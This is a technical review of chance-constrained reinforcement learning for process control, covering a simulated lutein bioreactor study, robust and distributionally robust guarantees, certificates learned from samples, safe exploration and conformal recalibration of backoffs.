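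If a run returned to an earlier state and action, it would now get the same outcome. Each run thus follows one possible version of the process, and the policy trains on many such versions.

The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether the model's errors are independent from day to day or persist through a run. Suppose the error in daily biomass growth has a standard deviation of 0.01 grams per litre, and the average batch ends 0.05 below the limit. With independent errors, the standard deviation after six days is 0.024, and about 2 per cent of batches exceed the limit. If the error stays the same throughout each run, the standard deviation is 0.06, and 20 per cent exceed it. Conditions in a real batch change from day to day, so the true risk should lie between these two figures.

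The printed variance formula omits the noise variance σ², which a simulation of new batches should include. The formula describes only uncertainty about the underlying function, which would shrink towards zero with unlimited data, even though cultures would still vary. Software for Gaussian processes often adds σ² automatically, so the omission may affect only the printed formula.

The simulation also samples the errors of the three Gaussian processes independently. In the equations, lutein forms in proportion to biomass, so a culture that grows faster than predicted probably makes more lutein too. The third limit applies to lutein minus 1.67 times biomass, where these linked errors partly cancel. Sampling the errors independently leaves out this cancellation and probably makes the simulated spread of that quantity too wide.

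### Backoffs and a penalty from the same variance

The model's variance has two uses in training, and the first is to set the backoffs. For limit j, the backoff is

bⱼ = ξⱼ √((1 − ι)/ι) σⱼ,

where σⱼ is the model's standard deviation for the limited quantity, the square root is Cantelli's factor (about 55 for the share ι = 0.00033), and ξⱼ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. If the model predicts biomass with a standard deviation of 0.005 grams per litre, the full backoff is 0.27, and a multiplier of 0.1 reduces it to 0.027. Where data are scarce and the standard deviation is 0.02, the same multiplier gives 0.11. The backoff therefore widens by itself in unfamiliar conditions. Petsagkourakis and colleagues had to simulate many runs to get their initial backoffs, and Mowbray and colleagues regard replacing that step with a formula as their main innovation.

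A backoff has no effect on a policy that stays far from every limit, even if the model knows nothing about the conditions there. Mowbray and colleagues therefore also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward:

r′ = r − 300 Σᵢ (σᵢ²/sᵢ²) − 34 × (overshoot of the tightened limits).

σᵢ² is the model's variance for concentration i, and sᵢ² is the variance of that concentration in the training data. If the model's standard deviation is 1 per cent of the standard deviation in the data, the penalty is 0.03 per step. At 10 per cent it is 3 per step, a fifth of the reward the final policy earned in a whole batch. The policy can therefore move away from the conditions in the training data only slightly or briefly without losing much of its reward. By comparison, exceeding the tightened biomass limit by 0.01 grams per litre adds a penalty of 0.34.

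The same variance enlarges both the backoffs and the penalty, so the method can count one source of uncertainty twice. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge this and expect tuning the multipliers to compensate.

Bayesian optimisation tunes the multipliers much as in Chance Constrained Policy Optimization, using simulations of each candidate policy on the learned model. This search does not use the stand-in process, so the final runs on that process are a fresh test of the policy, unlike the runs on the learned model.

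### What the lutein test found

Mowbray and colleagues allowed one bad batch in 1,000 (α = 0.001) and ran the final policy 500 times each on the model and the stand-in process. They compared the policy with four fixed plans, each computed in advance for a different starting state, and with a predictive controller that observed the state and replanned at every step.

| Controller | Tested on | Batches within all limits | Average objective |
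|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Learned model | 100% | 15.29 ± 0.11 |
| Learned policy | Stand-in process | 100% | 15.23 ± 0.10 |
| Four fixed plans | Stand-in process | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 ± 0.25 |
| Predictive controller | Stand-in process | 14.8% | 11.58 ± 4.07 |

The objective mostly measures the lutein harvested. The policy scored about 8 per cent lower than the fixed plans, but those plans broke a limit in more than nine batches out of ten.

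The learned model was accurate along the path the policy took. Mowbray and colleagues estimate that the gap between 15.29 and 15.23 corresponds to an error of 0.375 per cent in average lutein. When they left one training batch out and predicted it from its starting state and control plan, the average errors were larger, at 2.5 per cent for biomass, 4.3 per cent for nitrate and 2.2 per cent for lutein. These errors are not strictly comparable with the first, because random variation in a single batch mostly cancels in an average over 500.

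The penalty may have kept the policy where the model was accurate, as intended. But Mowbray and colleagues did not train a policy without it, so its contribution is unknown.

They also plotted how close the batches came to each limit. For biomass and nitrate, the results from the model and the stand-in process were almost indistinguishable. For the lutein ratio, the averages differed slightly, and the stand-in process's range lay inside the model's, as expected if independent errors exaggerate the model's spread. But these ranges run only from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so they do not show the tail in which one batch in 1,000 would fail.

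### From the inequalities to the claim

The problem with tightened limits is not equivalent to the original one, although Mowbray and colleagues write that it is. Boole's and Cantelli's inequalities both exclude some acceptable policies, so the tightened limits are at best sufficient, not necessary. In this study, meeting them does not guarantee that a policy satisfies the original constraints, for several reasons.

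Using each constraint's whole-batch share of the allowed violation probability in full at every step raises the guaranteed ceiling on joint violations from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

The variance in the backoff formula is also too small for the condition in which it appears. That condition compares the limit with the average state over all batches, so the variance should cover the full spread of batches at that step. The Gaussian process gives only the uncertainty of one further step from a known state. In the earlier example, that uncertainty would be 0.01 grams per litre, whereas the spread at harvest was between 0.024 and 0.06.

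One-step variance would be correct if the rule instead required the predicted average for the next day to stay below the tightened limit from every state a batch reaches. The training penalty, which applies to each simulated outcome, enforces neither rule exactly.

Any multiplier below 1 also removes the guarantee from Cantelli's inequality. The claim that the policy meets the joint constraint therefore rests on 500 batches without a violation on the stand-in process, which are too few to confirm a probability of 99.9 per cent.

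The lutein test also involved only mild model mismatch. The same equations generated the training data and stood in for the real reactor, so the model could be wrong only where the 32 well-spread batches left gaps or where the Gaussian processes misrepresented the variation. At a real plant, records usually cluster around the normal settings, and the sensors may have drifted or the strain or growth medium may have changed since engineers collected the data.

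The starting states also varied little. Initial biomass averaged 0.27 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 0.003. A batch started with 10 per cent more biomass would be more than eight standard deviations above the average, and the policy would never have trained on anything like it. Mowbray and colleagues left online updates of the policy to future work, though they note that engineers can recalibrate a predictive controller's model with new measurements while the process runs.

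### The benchmarks ignored uncertainty

Both benchmarks planned with the average values of the culture's properties. The best plan for an average batch often runs along a limit, and then about half of the real batches cross it. If a plan ran along four limits and the violations were independent, only about one batch in 16 would stay within all four, which is close to the observed 5 to 7 per cent. The comparison confirms that uncertainty matters, but not that reinforcement learning handles it better than other methods do.

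A fixed plan with backoffs would have been a fairer comparison, especially because the learned policy behaved almost like a fixed plan. Its actions hardly differed between batches, and Mowbray and colleagues describe the band of one standard deviation around them as "essentially non-existent". They take this as a sign of robust feedback control, but feedback reduces variation in the process by changing the actions. The policy seems more likely to have learned a cautious plan that is insensitive to the culture's properties, though the scale of the plot could hide small corrections.

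The reward may have encouraged this. If its weights apply to the units as printed, changing the nitrate inflow by 10 milligrams per hour from one day to the next incurs a penalty of 16, which is more than the policy's total reward for a batch.

The predictive controller's low objective needs another explanation, since replanning should normally help. Mowbray and colleagues attribute it to the controller often finding no plan that respected the limits, for instance because the batch had already broken one. The controller then solved a substitute problem, meant to keep violations small. As printed, this problem subtracts 10 times the quantity "lutein minus 1.67 times biomass" at every step, even when the limit holds. One milligram of lutein per litre earns 4 at harvest but costs 10 at each earlier step that the plan still covers. A controller following this formula would avoid making lutein,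 which could account for part of the gap between 11.58 and 15.23. (The printed problem also keeps the limits that had made the original unsolvable, so the code probably differs from it.)

Mowbray and colleagues say that these benchmarks do not represent the best predictive controllers. They also could not tell whether the policy's advantage came from planning for uncertainty or from how the Gaussian processes modelled that uncertainty. Giving the same Gaussian processes to a predictive controller with backoffs, like the one in the 2019 study that inspired the method, would help to distinguish these explanations.

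They expect the advantage to grow with more uncertainty, because 5 per cent uncertainty is at the low end for such processes. That is plausible when the comparison is with controllers that ignore uncertainty. But more uncertainty would require larger backoffs, which would increase the 8 per cent loss.

### Collecting new data in every round

The lutein method collects its data once and discourages the policy from straying far from that data. If runs are easy to perform, an engineer can instead collect new data wherever the current policy goes. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (Celik, Abdulsamad and Peters, 2019) does this for two simulated swing-up tasks, in which a motor must bring a hanging pendulum upright.

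In each round, the method runs the current controller 50 times and fits a separate linear model with normally distributed noise to each time step. Dynamic programming on these models determines how strongly the feedback corrects deviations. A second optimisation then adjusts the planned actions so that the average path stays within tightened limits. The amount of tightening, called the backoff, comes from the normal quantile, with the violation probability divided equally among the time steps.

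They compared the method with the same algorithm without limits, over 20 trials per task. Rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Task | Final reward with chance constraints | Final reward without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a rotating arm | −65 | −110 |
| Pendulum on a cart | −31 | −930 |

In the cart task, the algorithm without constraints never swung the pendulum up. It planned movements and forces that the equipment could not produce, so the runs departed from the plan and the linear models fitted them badly. The constraints improved performance by keeping the optimiser where its model was accurate. The uncertainty penalty in the lutein study has a similar purpose.

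Celik and colleagues report rewards and planned paths but not how often the executed runs broke a limit, so they do not test whether the chance constraint holds. Their backoffs account for the noise around each fitted line but not for errors in the line itself, which 50 runs determine only approximately. The Gaussian processes in the lutein study do account for uncertainty in the fitted model.

The approach would be impractical for the lutein reactor because its batches take too long. The cart task used 55 rounds. Fifty runs of that task take under two minutes of simulated time, while 50 batches in one reactor would take 300 days.

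### Policies on physical equipment

Neither study involved physical equipment. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a learned model with reality more directly, using a hydraulic test rig. One policy trained on the rig and another only on a model learned from data, with the same training settings. Each policy adjusted the gains of a force controller, which determine how strongly it reacts to errors. On the slowest test signal, the two policies tracked the required force about equally well. On the other three, the policy trained on the model had errors 13 to 17 per cent larger.

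The results table also includes a controller with fixed gains. Its tracking error was as low as or lower than that of the policy trained in simulation on all four signals, whereas the policy trained on the rig beat the fixed-gain controller on three. In this case, training on the learned model lost the whole benefit of reinforcement learning for tracking. The comparison does not cover how often a limit was broken.

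Transfer can also fail outright. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that the first swing-up policy trained in simulation failed on a laboratory cart and pendulum. The researchers then looked for the most important model parameters and varied them during training (domain randomisation). *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares training on a detailed model of a laboratory system with training on a linear approximation, and concludes that the training model should closely mimic the physical system.

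In the longest industrial test, reported by the Japanese control company Yokogawa (2022), a reinforcement learning policy ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not handle the changing weather and the use of waste heat.

The engineers trained the policy on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then checked its decisions against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Next they gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The policy controlled the column only after these checks, with the plant's existing interlocks and emergency systems still in place.

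According to Yokogawa (2023), the policy then controlled the column for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. It used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and the company observed no problems. It also kept working after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, which is some evidence that it tolerates a process different from its simulator. The plant's owner then adopted it permanently.

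These are the company's own accounts, and they contain no violation probability. Even if every day of a full year counted as an independent run without a violation, the lower bound on the daily probability of no violation would be 99.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Successive days in one column are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The record also covers the policy and the interlocks operating together, so it does not show how safe the policy would be alone.

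Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports a larger installation of the same algorithm. Several coordinated policies control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the existing safety functions.

### Benchmarks for a changed process

Most benchmarks for process control do not yet measure how much safety a policy loses when the process differs from its model, though a shared benchmark could. PC-Gym, a benchmark collection by Bloor and colleagues, recommends the joint violation probability as a key measure of safety, but its main comparisons test each policy in the environment where it was trained, with measurement noise as the only uncertainty. The predictive controller used as the baseline is given all future disturbances, so it provides an upper limit on performance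 rather than a realistic comparison.

The more recent collection *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) adds planning and scheduling problems, including chemical ones, and reports violations as explicit costs. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) simulates a polymer reactor that switches between product grades. Operators often intervene by hand during these switches, so plants have rich records to learn from.

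*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside process control, does test controllers on changed processes. It requires a controller to succeed with probability at least 0.9 on the original simulation and on each of several altered versions. Wei, Ali and colleagues designed it for AI coding agents, which write controllers as ordinary programs, but they graded neural network policies in the same way.

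The network policies for three simulated walking robots passed a basic walking test in the original simulation. When the motors were 20 per cent weaker, the two-legged walker fell and the humanoid succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs. The one-legged hopper failed under three of the four changes to its simulation, and under two of those it never stayed upright.

After retraining with domain randomisation, the walker and humanoid policies passed the altered tests, though the walker policy earned less reward than the original. The hopper policy still failed after two million training steps. Many of the agent-written controllers also failed the altered tests. Those designed only for speed usually fell, while some designed with the alterations in mind passed.

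Each grade comes from 40 runs. If all 40 succeed, the failure probability is at most 7.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is enough to confirm the requirement. However, the grader seems to compare the raw success rate with 0.9, so 36 successes would also pass, even though the true failure probability could then be as high as 21 per cent.

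## Can a guarantee cover a model that is wrong?

An engineer who wants to extend a bound on the violation probability from the simulator to the real process has to know how much the two can differ. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If an event has probability 0.30 under the model and 0.34 in the real process, the distance is at least 0.04.

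"The run breaks a limit at some step" is one such event. For a fixed policy, therefore,

| P_real(violation) − P_model(violation) | ≤ D,

where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole runs.

### How errors add up over a run

If, for every state and action, the model's distribution of the next state is within a distance d of the real one, then D ≤ 6d. The proof replaces the model with the real process one step at a time. The first hybrid uses the real process for step one and the model for the other five, the second uses the real process for two steps, and so on. Each hybrid differs from the one before it in a single transition, so the two are at most d apart, and the six replacements add up to at most 6d. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same argument in a proof about language models.

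With d = 0.001, the gap can reach 0.006, six times a violation budget of 0.001. For example, suppose the model omits a pump fault that occurs with probability 0.001 at each step and always breaks the nitrate limit. A policy that never fails on the model then fails in about 0.6 per cent of real batches (1 − 0.999⁶).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) tightens the bound given by the sum by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 minus their distance. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap, so D ≤ 1 − (1 − d)⁶. For d = 0.2, this gives 0.74, while the sum gives a useless 1.2. For small d, the two bounds hardly differ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that improvements have to come from how the model is trained, because the analysis can hardly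 be tightened further.

Averaging the one-step error over the states that the process visits helps, because errors in states the policy never reaches then do not count. A lemma in *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Policy Design for Relay and Power Optimization* (2022) does this for the state at a single step. A joint constraint needs more than that, but the same averaging works in the bound on whole runs.

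### Why small budgets need very accurate models

To keep the gap over six steps below 0.001, the distance at each step must be below 0.00017. Two normal distributions with the same spread are that close only if their means differ by less than about 0.0004 standard deviations. If daily biomass growth varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 grams per litre, the model has to predict its mean to within about 4 micrograms per litre. Reducing the standard error of an average to that level would take nearly six million observations at a single state and action. Mowbray and colleagues had 192 transitions in total for their lutein model.

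The bound is demanding because it covers every event, including those unrelated to safety. Suppose the real mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher than the model's, which makes the distance 0.04. The probability of exceeding a limit 3.09 standard deviations above the model's mean is 0.0010 under the model and 0.0014 in reality, a change only a hundredth as large as the bound allows. An engineer who can justify a narrower description of the error, such as "a small shift in the mean", can therefore give a much tighter guarantee.

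### A set of models instead of one

Robust methods build on such descriptions. The engineer defines a set of models 𝒰 that should contain the real process and requires

P(violation under model M) ≤ α for every M in 𝒰.

If the real process is in the set, the constraint holds for it too, and nobody needs to know which member it is.

In reinforcement learning, this idea mostly appears as the robust constrained Markov decision process, which limits an expected cost instead of a violation probability. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) assigns a set of possible transition probabilities to each state and action, and limits the expected cost under the worst of them. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives a general definition, which becomes an ordinary constrained Markov decision process when the set contains only one model.

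Assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and capping the expected total at α enforces the joint chance constraint under every model in the set, just as it does for a single model. Because these papers discount later costs, the cap has to be lower than α. With a discount factor of 0.9 and six steps, a cap of 0.53α is low enough.

The sets are usually rectangular, meaning the worst transition probabilities can be chosen separately for every state and action. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains that the worst-case model can then change at every time step. This lets dynamic programming find the worst case one step at a time, but it makes the policy more cautious. For example, if a culture's growth rate is unknown but constant, a rectangular set also includes models in which the culture grows fast whenever biomass is near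 its limit and slowly whenever nitrate needs to be used up.

The choice of set matters more than the algorithm. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that its training method converges to a policy that meets the constraints for every model in the set, and works this out for a contamination set, where the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − c and can be anything otherwise. With c = 0.001, the opponent can send the reactor to an unsafe state with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever the policy does, so the worst-case violation probability over six steps is at least about 0.006. No policy can meet a budget of 0.001 on this set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows more general sets, as long as the worst-case value can be computed, but any set that permits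 rare arbitrary jumps will still have a minimum violation probability that no policy can reduce.

### Distributions close to the data

A distributionally robust chance constraint bounds the probability of violation for every distribution in a given family. Cantelli's inequality already provides such a bound for a single constraint, since it holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* (Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) develops tractable approximations for joint constraints when only the mean, covariances and range of the uncertain quantities are known.

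Another family is the Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. The ball contains every distribution within a radius θ of the N recorded samples. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* uses an exact test for whether a decision is safe for the whole ball:

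(1/N) × (sum of the αN smallest distances from a sample to the unsafe region) ≥ θ.

The left side is the least movement that would make a fraction α of the samples unsafe. If every sample is equally far from the limit, that distance must be at least θ/α. With θ = 0.001 grams per litre, the required distance is 0.02 grams per litre for a budget of 0.05, and 1 gram per litre for a budget of 0.001, which is more than a third of the biomass limit.

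The test can handle several limits at once, but the resulting optimisation problem has yes-or-no variables for every sample and becomes too slow to solve when there are many samples. Splitting α among the limits takes less computation. Each limit's violation probability must then stay within its own share of α for every distribution in the ball. If the limits are linear and the decision does not affect the random part, each one becomes the original limit minus a constant that can be calculated beforehand, which is again a backoff.

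Boole's inequality becomes more conservative inside a robust constraint, because each limit's violation probability is evaluated under its own worst distribution. Suppose the set contains two distributions. Under the first, 4 per cent of batches break the biomass limit and none break the nitrate limit. Under the second, these percentages are reversed. The joint violation probability is 4 per cent under either distribution, but the worst cases for the two limits add up to 8 per cent.

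*Optimized Bonferroni Approximations of Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints* shows that the split with the best shares is exact when the uncertainties are separable, meaning that each limit has its own uncertain quantities. If nothing is known about how these quantities depend on each other, the family of possible distributions includes some under which violations never coincide, and for those Boole's inequality holds with equality. A reactor's uncertainties are not separable, because one growth rate affects biomass, nitrate and lutein together.

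The Wasserstein test would also be hard to apply to a trained policy. Each sample would be a set of culture properties, and the engineer would have to find the nearest set to it that makes the policy break a limit.

### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi directly compute a worst-case violation probability for a policy learned from samples of an unknown process. Their constraints limit the accumulated cost of a run, so the state includes the remaining cost allowance. Each action reduces this allowance, and the run fails when the allowance becomes negative. This extends the safety bit of Schmid and colleagues, which records only whether a run has already failed. To keep the number of states finite, Lu and Yi round the initial allowance down and each action's cost up, so the rounding can only overstate the risk.

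They then draw n next states for every state and action and record the observed frequencies p̂. The confidence set contains every distribution p with

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ κ, where κ = [(k − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(M/ζ)] / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p̂/p) weighted by the observed frequencies. M is the number of state–action pairs, and k is a known cap on how many next states any pair can lead to. With probability at least 1 − ζ, each of the M sets contains its pair's true distribution. The term ln(M/ζ) comes from using Boole's inequality to divide ζ equally among the pairs.

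A next state that never appeared in the data can still have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−κ) in the set. In the larger of Lu and Yi's experiments, this limit is 0.7 per cent after 5,000 draws.

The certificate is the result of a backward recursion. Let q(s, b, t) be the worst-case probability of failure from state s with remaining allowance b at step t. At the last step, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Before that,

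q(s, b, t) = max over p in the set of Σ p(s′) q(s′, b′, t + 1),

where b′ is the allowance after the charge for the current action. If the sets contain the true distributions, q is at least the true failure probability for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The correction for testing many candidates is therefore unnecessary.

Finally, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificates are below the permitted probabilities by at least a small margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved", which can mean that no safe policy exists or that there is too little data to certify one.

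### How much data the certificates need

Up to logarithmic factors and the cap k, the total number of draws that suffices is proportional to

M × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

Here γ is the discount factor, ε the tolerated loss of reward, and ρ the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in general. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. With a budget of 0.001, the margin must be below 0.001.

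The proof adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the H steps and converts the total into a total variation distance of at most √(Hκ/2). This bound grows with the square root of H, more slowly than the earlier sum, because the divergence contains more information about the error than a cap on the one-step distance does.

The main experiment simulates a power network with 14 nodes and a battery. It has 176 states, five actions and 145 candidate policies. The probability that discounted line overloads exceed a threshold must be at most 0.15. Lu and Yi repeated the procedure 60 times for each sample size.

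| Draws per state and action | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that found the best safe candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

At 5,000 draws, the total is 4.4 million. A method that instead capped the expected cost returned no policy with 10,000 draws or fewer. However, even the first certified policies earned only 0.3 per cent less reward than the best one.

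A second, artificial problem with a limit of 0.13 shows a larger benefit. With eight million draws per state and action, the certified policies earned 13 per cent more on average than those chosen under the expected-cost cap, and came within 0.1 per cent of the best safe candidate. Every policy that the certificate accepted was truly safe. With 2,000 draws, 120 of 150 trials were unresolved.

Lu and Yi also trained a policy by gradient methods, without a table of transition probabilities, and validated it on 602,267 fresh runs. The measured violation rate was 12.62 per cent, and the upper bound of 12.79 per cent was just below the limit. A Clopper–Pearson bound would have needed roughly 140,000 runs for the same precision. This method does not guarantee that the policy is close to the best one, and the validation can end in "unresolved".

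Violation budgets of 0.13 and 0.15 are far easier to certify than a budget of 0.001. In a six-step process with the power network's settings, where any violation counts as failure, a policy whose data contain no violations has a certificate of 1 − e^(−6κ). This certificate falls to 0.001 only after about 285,000 draws for every state-action pair. Directly testing one finished policy takes far less data, 2,995 runs without a violation, because the certificate must cover all the policies in advance.

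The assumptions are also restrictive. The process must have finitely many states, and each action may lead to only a few next states, at most three or four in the experiments. If a day's variation spreads a culture over five grid cells in each of three concentrations, an action can already lead to 125 next states. The algorithm also requires a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best certified policy. Lu and Yi prove that this exact planning is NP-hard in general, although in their experiments they could check every candidate.

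Most importantly, the samples must come from the real process, started from any state the algorithm chooses. A reactor cannot be reset to an arbitrary state, and a guarantee based on simulator samples would hold only for the simulator.

Lu and Yi take the permitted violation probability of each constraint as given, so a designer with a joint limit on the probability of violation still has to split it among the constraints. For limits like the reactor's, the designer can avoid the split by defining a single cost that equals 1 whenever any limit is broken, and setting the allowance for that cost so low that one violation exceeds it, even after discounting.

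### Dividing the budget between randomness and model error

A robust guarantee can fail because the set does not contain the real process, which has probability at most ζ, or because the batch breaks a limit even though the set contains the process, which has probability at most δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability that the next batch breaks a limit is at most ζ + δ, taken over the randomness in both the data and the batch.

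If an operator wants this total to be at most 0.001, the usual confidence of 95 per cent is too low, because ζ alone would be 0.05. The operator could instead set ζ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.0009, then divide δ equally among the lutein reactor's three limits, allowing each a violation probability of 0.0003 over a whole batch.

A small ζ increases κ only slightly, because κ depends on ζ through a logarithm. In the power network with 5,000 draws, lowering ζ from 0.05 to 0.0001 increases κ by 18 per cent. Lowering δ by the same factor of 500 would be much more restrictive, so most of the allowed violation probability should go to the randomness of the process.

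The two kinds of failure have different consequences in practice. If 10,000 plants each built their own set with ζ = 0.0001, about one set could be expected to miss its plant's real process. That plant might break a limit in every batch, while the others kept their violation probability within δ. Lu and Yi keep ζ and δ separate, which makes sense for an operator with only one plant, who cannot average over 10,000.

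### Staying within limits while learning

The methods described so far finish learning before the policy controls anything. If the policy learns on the real process, exploration (deliberately trying unfamiliar actions) can break a limit.

Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane (2021), in *Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, control this risk with a rough linear model and a known bound on its error. At each step, their rule has three cases:

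1. If the state is within its limits and the predicted next state would be too, even with the largest possible error, add normally distributed noise to the policy's action.
2. If the state is within its limits but the prediction is not safe, apply no input.
3. If the state is outside its limits, apply a prepared sequence of inputs that brings it back.

The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (distance from the worst predicted state to the limit) / (g z),

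where g is how far a unit of input moves the limited quantity and z is a normal quantile. For several limits, the smallest σ applies. This is the backoff formula solved for the spread, so the limit stays where it is and the exploration shrinks to fit.

In the simulation, a quantity had to stay between −10 and 10 with probability 0.95 at every step. Returning from outside this range can take two steps, so the rule requires a probability of √0.95, or about 0.975, whenever the state is inside. Boole's inequality allows the remaining 0.025 to be split equally between the two limits, which gives z = 2.24. If the predicted value is 0, an error of at most 0.4 leaves a margin of 9.6 to each limit, so σ is 9.6/2.24, or about 4.3.

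Over 15,000 training episodes, learning was safe but slow with σ fixed at 1. With σ fixed at 10, learning was fast, but the probability of meeting all the limits fell below 95 per cent at some steps. Adjusting σ kept learning fast and the probability above 95 per cent throughout. Okawa and colleagues call the 95 per cent requirement a joint chance constraint, but it covers the limits jointly only within each step. For an episode of 15 steps, Boole's inequality guarantees only that at least 25 per cent of episodes are free of violations. Raising that guarantee to 95 per cent would require a probability of 0.9967 at each step.

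The 2021 method also assumes that a safe state stays safe when the input is zero, and that nothing except exploration is random. *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance* (Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) drops the first assumption and adds a normally distributed disturbance with known mean and covariance. On a simulated pendulum and a robot arm with such disturbances, only the 2022 method reached the required probability at every step.

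Both versions need inputs that bring the state back within its limits. A bioreactor may have no such inputs, because turning off the feed and the light does not remove biomass that has already grown.

Other methods restrict exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) guides training with a predictive controller, using a chosen limit on the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state. *ActSafe* (2024) maintains a set of plausible models and updates it after each episode. Among the policies it classifies as safe, it explores with the one that visits the most uncertain states.

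### Recalibrating from new runs

Once a policy controls the real process, the engineer can measure the model's errors on each batch and use conformal prediction to turn them into a backoff, without assuming any particular distribution. Each batch gets one score, the largest amount by which any constrained quantity came closer to its limit than the model had predicted, with all quantities on a common scale. Suppose there are 19 scores, and the next batch is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 batches is equally likely. Then the next score exceeds all 19 with probability at most 1/20. A backoff equal to the largest of the 19 scores is therefore large enough with probability at least 95 per cent, provided that the policy keeps the model's predictions within the tightened limits.

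Because each batch has only one score, this covers all eighteen checks without splitting the budget among them. It again needs many batches, though. A budget of 0.001 requires 999 scores, which would take one reactor more than 16 years at six days per batch.

Changing the backoff also changes the policy's behaviour, so the old scores may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. The engineer can collect new scores after every change, or use an adaptive version that widens the backoff after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. The adaptive version keeps the long-run frequency of misses near its target even when the process drifts, but does not limit the probability of a miss in the next batch.

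Data can refute the assumptions behind these methods more easily than they can confirm them.

| Method | Assumption about the error | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | A cap on the distance at every step | Large errors show up quickly, but confirming a tiny cap takes millions of observations |
| Wasserstein ball | The real distribution is within the radius | New batches can reveal a shift, but a rare failure may be missing from all of them |
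| Lu and Yi | Independent draws from an unchanging process, few next states | One next state too many refutes the cap |
| Okawa and colleagues, 2021 | An error bound that holds for all states and inputs | One larger error refutes it, but no finite number of small ones proves it |
| Okawa and colleagues, 2022 | The same, plus a normal disturbance with known mean and covariance | Tests can reject normality near the centre but reveal little about the tails |
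| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable batches | Tests can detect drift only after it has begun |

Prediction errors are much more useful than violations for detecting drift. If the real violation probability rises from 0.001 to 0.006, the first violation takes 167 batches on average, or almost three years in one reactor. But if the cause is a shift of half a standard deviation in daily growth, the engineer has 36 daily errors after six batches, and their average is three standard errors from zero if they are independent.
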